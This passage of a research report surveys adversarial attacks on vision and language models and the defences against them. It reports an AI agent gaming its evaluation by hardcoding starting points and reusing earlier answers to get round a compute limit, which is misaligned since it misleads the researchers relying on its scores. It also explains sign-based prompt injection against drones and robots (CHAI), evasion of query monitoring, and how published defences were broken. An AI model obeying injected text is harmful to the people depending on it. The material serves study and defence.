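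*Claudini* contains evidence for two readings of these results. One is that the agent automated a piece of research, since it proposed changes, tested them and produced better methods than the published ones. The other is that it tuned and combined human ideas very efficiently.

The second reading has strong support. Panfilov and colleagues traced how the programs developed and found that most of the progress came from combining parts of existing methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape when a search got stuck, such as replacing some tokens at random and starting again from there. One of these, iterated local search, was already a known technique in optimisation. In separate runs, Claude Opus 4.6 and another model, Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same combination of two published methods. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that the combination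 may be a local optimum, a solution that small changes don't improve even if a better one exists.

They also ran the agent on Qwen-2.5-7B with only GCG to start from. Its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. If the loss is an average over the required tokens, as the published algorithms compute it, 2.12 means that the model typically gave each token a probability of about 12%, and 0.12 means about 89%. GPT-5.5 also depended on the library, with a loss of 1.06 when it had the full library and 6.03 when it had only GCG.

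The restricted agents could still use the internet. Claude Opus 4.6 found another published method there and downloaded a small model that the method needed, so even the 2.12 result didn't come from scratch. That result was also worse than the 1.41 that Optuna reached by tuning a human-designed method on the same model. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

However, the agent did more than tune the methods in the library. Optuna could only change numbers within one method, whereas the agent could take a component from one method and fit it into another. This requires some understanding of what the components do, or at least the ability to write code that makes them work together. Many of the 33 human-designed methods are themselves variations on GCG, so a definition of research that excludes recombination would also exclude much human work. A fairer comparison would have been with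 a search program that could also swap components between methods, much as AutoDA combined operations. If such a program had matched the agent, the language model's contribution would look much smaller.

Panfilov and colleagues think their set-up may have held the agent back. The agent learned about an idea only by running a complete attack, whereas a human researcher would also examine intermediate steps and try to find out why an idea failed. They therefore regard their results as a lower limit on what such agents can do. They may be right, but the experiments don't test this. So far, there is evidence that agents can improve a well-developed family of attacks, but not that they can start a new one. AutoDA's formula, which came from random search, is arguably as original as anything the language models produced.

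### Why attack research suits automation

A computer can usually check whether an attack on a model works, while in many fields an agent's ideas are hard to evaluate without experts or long experiments. For an image classifier, the computer confirms that the altered images stay within the allowed amount of alteration and counts how many the model gets wrong. Nobody has to understand why the attack works. The check also measures partial success, so an agent can tell that a change to the attack that lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% is progress and build on it.

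Trials are also quick. In one of the *Claudini* runs, GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments would take less than a day and a half. Carlini and colleagues' agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence to run. Defenders have no equally simple check, because a defence that has survived every attack so far may still fail against the next one.

An agent can also exploit an easily computed score without doing what the researchers wanted. In another *Claudini* run, Claude Opus 4.6 began trying many random starting points and writing the best one into its program. Later it started each attack from the previous attack's answer, which got round the limit on computation. These two tricks reduced the loss from about 1.2 to 0.03 without improving the method, and they account for roughly half of the run's 189 versions. A starting point chosen for one practice problem helps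 little on others, so testing on problems the agent hasn't seen exposes such tricks. L-AutoDA's slow start shows the same problem without such tricks, since its search optimised exactly what the score measured and ignored the number of queries.

In all these experiments, the program could practice without limit on a model the researchers ran themselves. An agent would learn much more slowly if each trial used up queries to a closely monitored commercial service, or if someone had to print a sticker and drive a car past it.

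## Do the attacks work on cars, drones and other physical systems?

An attacker who uploads an altered file controls every pixel the model receives. To mislead a car or drone, the attacker has to put an object or a light in its surroundings and rely on its camera to capture it. Such attacks have worked on real machines. In *FlyTrap* (2025), a patterned umbrella caused consumer drones to crash or fly close enough to be captured. But when researchers tried published traffic-sign attacks on four commercial cars, nearly all the attacks failed.

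### From pixels to printed patterns

A stop sign in the United States is about 75 centimetres wide. A camera that spreads 2,000 pixels over 50 degrees records it about 170 pixels wide from 10 metres away, but only 34 pixels wide from 50 metres. A 2-centimetre detail shrinks from nearly five pixels to less than one. Printing slightly alters the pattern's colours, sunlight and shade change them further, and the viewing angle distorts its shape. The camera then adjusts the exposure and compresses the picture. Faint noise of 8/255 is unlikely to survive this, and it would also have to cover things the attacker can't reach, such as the sky.

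Physical attackers therefore usually make a large change to a small area. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that replaces part of the scene:

altered image = (1 − m) × image + m × patch

In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues made a sticker that, when placed next to a banana, caused a classifier to answer "toaster". A year later, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a speed limit sign. The stickers were easy to see, but to a driver they would look like ordinary vandalism.

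Light can mislead these systems too, as printed patterns can. Many cameras read out a picture row by row, so a lamp that flashes fast enough lights some rows differently from others. *New Attack Against Self-Driving Car AI* (Schneier, 2024) describes GhostStripe, which uses this effect. To get the timing right, its targeted version needs a device on the power wire of the car's camera. Someone might attach the device while the car is in for maintenance.

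### Expectation over transformations

The standard way to make a pattern survive all these changes is to optimise its average success over many random views. Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced this method, called expectation over transformations, in 2017. Let T(δ) be the picture that a camera would take of the pattern δ from a random distance and angle, with random lighting, blur and colour error. The attacker's problem is then:

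maximise the average of P(t given T(δ)) over random views T

P is the probability that the target model gives t, the wrong answer the attacker wants. At each step, the program draws a batch of random views and simulates the picture for each. It backpropagates through the model and the simulated camera to compute each picture's gradient with respect to the pattern, then changes the pattern along the average of these gradients.

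Suppose one pattern produces the wrong answer with 99% probability from one view and 5% from nine others, while a second produces it with 60% probability from all ten. A search using only a photograph from the first view would select the first pattern. Expectation over transformations averages over all ten views, so it selects the second pattern, which averages 60% against 14.4% for the first. The second pattern is much more useful beside a road, even though its highest probability is lower.

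The method makes a pattern robust only to the variation that the simulation includes. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *DepthVanish* that a type of pattern that disrupts distance estimates in digital tests did poorly when printed. A high success rate in simulation is therefore weak evidence that a pattern will work on a printed object.

### Signs that give orders

Some experimental robots use a multimodal model to decide what to do next, and a model that can read may follow instructions on a sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of searching for signs that have this effect. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that a model processes for someone else. People can read the sign too, and the attack has no perturbation budget.

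Whether a sign misleads a driving system can depend on its colours as well as its words. One of the targets was DriveLM, a driving system that gives a multimodal model pictures from six cameras and a series of questions. In one scene, it correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that said "Proceed". When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the system's decision changed from stopping to going.

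The search looks for one sign s that works in as many photographs as possible:

maximise the number of photographs I for which f(p, g(I, s)) = t

Here p is the robot's text prompt, g pastes the sign into the photograph, and t is the command the attacker wants. The formula is a version of expectation over transformations that uses a set of photographs as the views and counts successes instead of averaging probabilities. The search has two stages:

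1. A language model, GPT-4, suggests short phrases. It knows the robot's task, the prompt and the attacker's goal. The program pastes each phrase into the photographs in plain, strongly contrasting colours, queries the target model and reports the score back to GPT-4, which then suggests a different phrase. This produces a list of up to ten phrases.
2. A second program draws random combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, tests them and keeps the best. It then makes similar combinations more likely in the next round. In a simplified version, if six of the ten best signs had yellow letters, about 60% of the next signs would have them too.

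The attacker needs to know the prompt and be able to query the target model, but doesn't need its weights.

Burbano and colleagues tested attacks on three tasks, each with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model. In the first, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing. The second was DriveLM. The third was CloudTrack, a system that drones use to look for an object that matches a description, such as a particular police car. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

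| Task | Model | No sign, new pictures | Sign, pictures used in the search | Sign, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM | InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| CloudTrack | InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports a 68.1% attack success rate for the landing task, lower than both GPT-4o figures in the paper by Burbano and colleagues. InternVL often gave the answer the attacker wanted even without a sign, so on DriveLM the attack raised the rate of that answer by only about 18 percentage points on new pictures. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but followed the signs more often, which the researchers attribute to its better reading.

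The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance, though the attack needed both in the landing task. With GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, the listed phrases in plain colours 25.5%, and the full method 72.8%. Optimising over many pictures also helped signs in the landing task work on new ones. Signs designed for a single picture succeeded 84.4% of the time on that picture but 48.4% on new ones, whereas the sign designed for many pictures did almost equally well on both.

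These tests used still pictures. Another test used a flight simulator, where the view changed as the drone moved. With a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone chose a roof strewn with debris over a clear one in 92% of runs. Without the sign, it always chose the clear roof.

The only real vehicle in the study was a small robot car. The researchers parked a second robot in front of it, so the right command was to stop. They printed signs telling the car to go on. GPT-4o gave the wrong command for 87.8% of photographs when the sign was on the second robot and 92.5% when it stood to one side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. In one case, GPT-4o's output mentioned a possible collision but still concluded from the sign that going forward was safe.

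The robot results count the commands the models gave in response to photographs, so they don't show how often a vehicle with its own obstacle sensor would have hit anything. Both models are well behind those of 2026, and the study didn't test newer models or a full-sized car. In the CloudTrack example, the attacker put "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car, which might well mislead a person too.

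### Stripes that change the distance

A pattern can also mislead a machine about how far away something is. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Its software finds the same point in both pictures, measures how far the point has shifted between them and calculates:

distance = focal length × spacing between the lenses ÷ shift

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.3 metres apart, a point 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels between the camera's two pictures. If the point lies on a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels, the pictures also match at shifts of 5 and 25 pixels. The software would place the object 60 metres away if it used the 5-pixel shift, and 12 metres away if it used the 25-pixel shift.

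The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes attacks that exploit this ambiguity. A team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, found the weakness in several sensors, in traditional matching algorithms and in AI models that estimate depth. In a driving test, they projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a car. The following vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place can be enough, and a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

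The announcement, dated 22 September, doesn't name the systems or say how large the errors were. The team will present the study at the ACM CCS security conference in November. Until then, earlier work on the same weakness is the best guide to whether the study is plausible. Xing and colleagues found that plainly repeated textures failed when printed, but they got much better results when they left regular gaps between the repetitions, which produced stripes. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes DoubleStar, a 2022 attack that created false depth readings from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day.

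*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) shows that a related attack can work by interfering with only one of the two lenses. A commercial stereo camera gave stable and nearly correct distances through clean lens covers, but scratches in front of one lens could corrupt its estimate. The other lens still had a clear view, but the software needs both pictures to calculate a distance. Unlike the striped pattern, this attack requires physical access to the camera.

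### Four commercial cars

Most research on road signs has tested models that academics trained or downloaded themselves. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently misled one commercial system in real driving, an early indication that the results might carry over to products. A result from one car is weak evidence about others, though, because manufacturers use different software.

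Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They chose the three published attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests, including RP2, the method behind the stop-sign stickers. All three are meant to stop the car from detecting a sign. The code was not public, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks from the papers, with advice from their authors. On the original surrogate models, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better, so errors in rebuilding them probably don't explain the results on the cars.

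Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs (one car did both), giving five functions to attack. With three attacks and two surrogate models for each function, there were 30 combinations. The team drove up to each altered sign three times, in sunshine and at 5 miles an hour, and counted an attack as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when it should have.

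Every run failed in 28 of the 30 combinations, and every run succeeded in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and no attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. One of the two successful attacks was RP2, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its own paper. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, had also worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

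An attack that works 30% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing in all three runs, so some of the 28 combinations may work occasionally. The overall pattern is still clear. How well an attack transfers between academic models is a poor guide to whether it will work on a particular car, and a product that resists most attacks may fail completely against one.

UC Irvine (2025) wrote in its own announcement that such attacks can cause cars to ignore road commands, brake without cause and speed. A misread sign could have those consequences, but the commercial tests measured only what appeared on the display.

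### Cars that remember signs

An attack that hides a sign in most of a car's camera pictures but not all may achieve nothing, because tracking software links the detections in successive pictures and typically keeps an object for up to about three seconds after the detector loses it. A car driving at 50 kilometres an hour takes 3.6 seconds to cover 50 metres, and a camera taking 30 pictures a second records 108 in that time.

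Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars they tested kept signs in memory for much longer. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars reacted to the missing sign every time, and kept it in memory until they had passed its position.

This memory makes hiding a sign harder and inventing one easier. Suppose the car has n separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others:

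chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five independent chances and p = 50%, the attacker hides a real sign only 3% of the time, because all five attempts must succeed, but creates a false one 97% of the time, because one success is enough. In practice, successive views are similar, so successes tend to occur together. If an attack works either at every chance or at none, both rates equal p and memory makes no difference.

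Published success rates are usually averages over pictures or distances, which hides this effect. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with memory included, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had the target's weights.

They suggest memory as one major reason the attacks failed on commercial cars, but it can't be the only one. The car without long memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that two attacks misled had long memory. Memory also can't protect a car that never detects the sign. The remaining failures probably reflect ordinary differences between the surrogates and the manufacturers' models, which outsiders can't inspect.

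### From a wrong reading to a dangerous action

When one component misreads a sign, the whole machine fails only if the error lasts long enough to change the machine's plan, no other component corrects it, and the resulting action is dangerous in that situation. An attack that hides a stop sign from a car's vision system may cause no harm at an empty junction, and in a car with a driver-assistance system, the driver can still see the sign.

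Few studies follow an attack through to the vehicle's movements. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three earlier attacks on four object detectors, together with the tracking, planning and control that follow detection. It identified design limits that kept the attacks from strongly affecting the vehicle, and proposed a new attack, SysAdv, that accounts for the whole system. The later stages may therefore resist an attack only because the attacker ignored them. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole vehicle with a pattern that makes it blend into the background when viewed by a stereo camera. The paper reports missed obstacles and faulty path planning in a complete driving system. These errors are closer to an accident than a wrong distance estimate is, but they are not collisions.

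Other sensors can catch an error if the attack doesn't affect them too. A printed sign that misleads a camera doesn't change the distances that lidar measures with laser pulses. But attackers can use lasers to add false points to lidar data. In Duke University's *WARNING*, Spencer Hallyburton, the lead author of a study of such an attack, recommends stereo cameras as a check on lidar. He adds that nobody has sufficiently validated software for deciding whether the two agree, or what the car should do if they don't.

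That decision determines which attack becomes easier. If a car brakes whenever either its camera or its lidar reports an obstacle, an attacker has to mislead both sensors to hide a real obstacle, but only one sensor to create a false obstacle. If the car brakes only when both agree, the reverse is true. Rampazzi points out that a sudden hard stop endangers the vehicles behind, so braking is not always the safe choice.

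*FlyTrap* shows how a machine's own movement can make an error worse. It attacks drones that follow a person by camera, using a patterned umbrella that the person carries. A drone that judges distance by how large its target looks will fly closer if its tracker outlines only a small part of the target. Each move changes the camera's view, so the search optimises the pattern to keep working as the drone approaches. The researchers designed the umbrellas using models whose weights they had, then tested them on three commercial drones whose model weights they did not have: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. The tests showed physical effects as well as tracking errors, with drones crashing or coming within reach.

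A surveillance system can fail just by misreading an image. Tsui (2026) reports in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* that the security researcher Bill Swearingen has designed patterns for clothing and car wraps that can hinder some surveillance algorithms. According to Money.it's *Le auto invisibili sono possibili?*, he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of these patterns, and the software failed to detect the car although the cameras recorded it normally. This demonstration on one car doesn't establish a success rate. An operator who searched only the software's records would miss the car, but anyone watching the video would see it.

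## Which defences hold against an automated attacker?

No known defence stops every automated attack. Adversarial training makes image classifiers much harder to mislead, and randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee against very small changes to the input. Most other published defences failed against attacks tailored to them. Their designers had usually tested them against unmodified standard attacks, such as projected gradient descent.

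### Misleading gradients

Many defences stop a standard attack only because they make the gradient it follows unreliable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at one machine-learning conference, all presented as resistant to attackers who had the model's weights. Seven of them relied on misleading gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the seventh partially.

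The table shows three of the seven defences, with the accuracy under attack that their designers reported and the accuracy that remained after the new attack. In all three cases, the attacker could make changes of about 8/255.

| Defence | Why the gradient fails | What the attacker did | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | It turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, which has no slope | Used a smooth approximation when computing the gradient | 80% → 30% |
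| Random resizing and padding | Each pass through the model gives a different gradient | Averaged the gradient over many random changes | 32.8% → 0% |
| PixelDefend | It cleans the picture through a very long computation, in which the gradient fades away | Computed the gradient as if cleaning left the picture unchanged | 46% → 9% |

Thermometer encoding with ten levels writes the colour value 0.66 as 1111110000. Adding the encoding made the network weaker than adversarial training alone, which would have kept accuracy at about 50%. The attack used in training worked poorly against the encoding, so the network was not trained on strong adversarial examples.

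Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of misleading gradients:

- A single step does more damage than many steps.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one with them.
- Some pictures resist even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient misses.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.

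Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Pictures altered using a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own attack, which used the weights, reduced it only to 80%. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can show none of the five signs and still have misleading gradients.

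### What an adaptive attacker changes

By 2020, researchers who designed new defences nearly always tested them against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from three leading conferences. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without refitting it to the new one.

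One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately spoils the gradient. In each layer, the network keeps only the largest tenth of the values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values are among the largest, so the network's output jumps. The designers combined this with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and reported 50.0% accuracy at 8/255. They tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with pictures altered to fool a separately trained copy.

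Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated instead of rising, and the search seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the network's scores along a random direction. Within a change of 0.1% to the input, the scores stayed level, jumped, and levelled off again, so the gradient described only the level stretch around the current input.

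The new attack therefore measures the slope differently. A person standing on one step of a staircase feels level ground, but can tell which way is up by comparing heights several steps apart. Similarly, the attack estimated the average slope around the picture from 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the budget, and repeated this for 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone. The attack needs about two million evaluations of the network per picture, but an attacker who has the weights needs only computing time to run them.

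Defences that try to detect altered pictures can fail when the attacker changes the goal of the search. Another of the thirteen defences added random noise to each picture and rejected it if the scores shifted in an unusual way. This catches standard attacks easily, because they stop either just past the decision boundary, where noise changes the answer, or at an abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered picture whose raw scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, and made the result withstand noise. The detector's designers said it caught 71.4% of altered pictures. Against this attack it caught none, and it was more likely to reject an ordinary picture than an altered one.

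Defences of language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve of them, most with success rates above 90%. For most of the twelve, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for each defence takes an expert's time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combines four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack, that anyone can run without choosing settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size. They start with large steps and halve the step size when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an input that moves it across a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, needs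 no gradient and uses 5,000 queries to the model.

The two gradient attacks differ in their loss. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a ratio of raw scores, which in its basic form is:

ratio = −(score of the correct label − highest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

Suppose a model scores a picture of a cat 9 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 2 for "fox". The ratio is then −(9 − 6)/(9 − 2) = −3/7, or about −0.43. The search looks for changes to the picture that raise the ratio above zero, where the label changes. Multiplying all the scores by 100, which is roughly what defensive distillation did, leaves the ratio unchanged, so the search can continue.

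Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. It found lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. They propose it as the minimum test for any new defence because it did well on every model they tried, without tuning and with fairly little computation. They don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

A fixed test such as AutoAttack can overestimate how well a defence holds. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists AutoAttack's result next to the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached. For one version of k-Winners-Take-All, AutoAttack left 18.5% accuracy, and many more runs of Square Attack helped reduce this to 7.4%. A defence called Stable Neural ODE fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker also used misleading images made against the network on which the defence was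 based. MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training, would rank first on CIFAR-10 with 75.28% if AutoAttack were the only test. It ranks second because an attack using a smooth approximation for the gradient reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

### Adversarial training

Two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined survived with their claims intact, and both were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues write its objective as one problem inside another:

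minimise, over the weights, the average over training images of [ the highest L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from the start of this report. For each batch of pictures, the training program attacks the current network, typically with ten steps of projected gradient descent, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered pictures correctly. If the program could always find the worst change, and the loss there were small enough, no permitted change would mislead the network on those pictures. In practice the search may miss the worst change, so training gives no guarantee.

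With a ten-step attack, the method takes nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They also trained their best network on 300 million synthetic pictures, although CIFAR-10 itself has only 60,000. On 2 April 2026 that network led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, with 93.68% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. This is a large improvement on the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, which has 44.04% under attack on the same list. But an attacker who has the weights can still mislead the best network on about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten, the RobustBench leader was only 42.66% accurate under attack.

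Defended networks also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table shows averages for three of the four groups.

| Pictures and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
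| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

About half of the comparisons use a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points and the other two losses hardly change. The true loss may be larger than these figures, because many defended networks trained on millions of extra pictures and most ordinary networks of the same design did not.

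More computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the results. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. Part of the shortfall from 100% comes from the test itself, because some attacks change a picture so that it looks like something else. For this reason, people in a small study also gave the expected label for only about 90% of the attacked pictures, so a score of 73.71% is closer to human performance than it appears.

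Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. The digit network that resisted attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, for example, lost nearly all its accuracy to Square Attack when the limit was on the Euclidean length of the whole change. A sticker or a sign with written instructions differs even more from what such a network was trained on.

### Robust image encoders for multimodal models

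The transferred attacks on commercial multimodal models work by changing the image encoder's output, so an adversarially trained encoder is an obvious remedy. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares medium-sized encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet-scale collections of labelled photographs with two large ones, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G. The large encoders were adversarially trained first on captioned pictures from the web and then on ImageNet.

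A language model can use an encoder only if the encoder's output carries the kind of information found in captions. To test for this information, the researchers fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's output to CLIP's embeddings. The large encoders did better than the medium-sized ones, which the researchers attribute to the large encoders' training on captions. The medium-sized encoders had no such training. Resistance on a classification test therefore poorly predicts how useful an encoder will be in a multimodal model.

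The usual tests also allow smaller changes than the attacks that matter here. RobustBench's limit on ImageNet is 4/255, while the strongest results against commercial models used 16/255. An encoder that resists the smaller change may still fail against one four times as large.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing proves that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, whatever search the attacker uses. The operator makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Write σ for the strength of the noise, pA for the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for any change whose Euclidean length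 is below

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into about 1.28 and 0.1 into about −1.28.

The formula follows from how far an attacker can shift the noisy copies. Changing the picture by a length r moves all the copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the leading label's position on the bell curve by r/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The two labels then become equally likely when r equals R.

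With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. This covers a change of 163 steps out of 255 to a single colour value. But if the change is spread evenly over the 150,000 values of a 224 by 224 picture, each value can move by only 0.4 of a step, which is less than an image file can record. In a small CIFAR-10 picture, each value can move by about three steps, compared with the eight that RobustBench allows.

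Stronger noise increases the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers pA. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5.

The certificate guarantees that the answer won't change within the certified radius, but the answer may have been wrong to begin with. The operator can only estimate pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and each answer requires many passes through the network. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that the usual form of smoothing covers only changes of limited Euclidean length. It gives no useful guarantee against a large sticker, whose changes far exceed the radius. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*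 (2021) cites Shadow Attack as a method that defeats certified defences. Such an attack doesn't disprove the theorem, because it can succeed only by making changes larger than the certified radius.

Other methods can guarantee a network's minimum accuracy when the change to each pixel is limited, but they greatly reduce its accuracy overall. For one CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the designers proved that accuracy can't fall below 32.24% when each pixel changes by at most 8/255, and AutoAttack reduced it to 32.64%. The proven minimum is therefore almost exact, but the network labels only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly.

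### Query monitoring and rate limits

An operator who keeps the weights private can also monitor the pictures users submit, the accounts they come from, and their order and timing. A search that relies on queries produces an obvious pattern. Gradient estimation sends pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite noise, and label-only attacks send long runs of pictures close to one decision boundary. A monitor can compare each upload with recent ones and flag large groups of near-duplicates. It has to allow some near-duplicates, because ordinary users also resend, crop and retouch the same photograph.

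Rate limits slow such searches. At 100 pictures a day, the 11,550 queries of a typical gradient-estimation attack would take nearly four months from one account. From 100 accounts they would take little more than a day, so the limit works only if the operator can recognise accounts that belong together. Attacks on language models also succeed less often with fewer queries. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model withstood 66% of attacks at the full query budget and 87% when the limit was 150 queries.

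These measures hardly affect an attack prepared on surrogate models, because the operator sees only the finished picture. O-Attack's uploads succeeded 77% of the time on average against ten commercial models. At that rate, an attacker needs about 1.3 uploads per success if failures are independent. Each upload can use a different photograph, so the operator has no near-duplicates to detect.

Defenders also can't monitor an attacker who has a copy of the product. Someone who buys a drone or downloads a malware detector can test inputs on it at home for as long as they like, even without seeing the weights.

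### Does automation favour the attacker?

An attacker can use a search program to find a misleading input, and a defender can use the same program to produce training examples or to test a model before release, so a better program helps both. But Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method will.

The attacker's freedom to choose the input adds to this advantage. The best CIFAR-10 network classifies 73.71% of attacked pictures correctly. If any of five randomly chosen pictures would serve the attacker's purpose, the chance that the network misclassifies at least one is 1 − 0.7371⁵, or 78%. With ten pictures, it is 95%. A spammer can usually choose among inputs in this way, but for an attacker who needs a particular stop sign misread, the relevant figure is the accuracy on a single picture.

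Defenders can test a model before attackers do, and with full access to it, which many attackers lack. The CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against an attacker who had its weights, and 64% against pictures made to fool another network. A defender who finds a weakness can retrain the model before anyone else discovers it. Defenders can also replace a deployed model when an attack appears, and an attacker who prepared inputs for the old version may then have to start again.

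Testing a system before release and retraining it on the attacks found helps more if retraining removes the underlying weakness, not only the known examples of it. The retrained Go programs beat the adversaries they had trained against but lost to new ones. Defenders must also settle on a version to release, which attackers can then study for as long as it stays in use.

Automation may change who can carry out adaptive attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that such attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own attack. AI agents have since broken more than a third of the published defences in one benchmark. A designer can run the same agents before publishing, which should expose many weak defences early. If the agents find nothing, a better agent may still break the defence, and designers have no comparable tool for inventing stronger defences. For now, automation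 probably helps attackers more when the target is a fixed model that they can copy or test in private. Defenders gain most when they keep the weights private and can retrain faster than attackers can adapt.

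## What should the operator of a deployed model assume about attackers?

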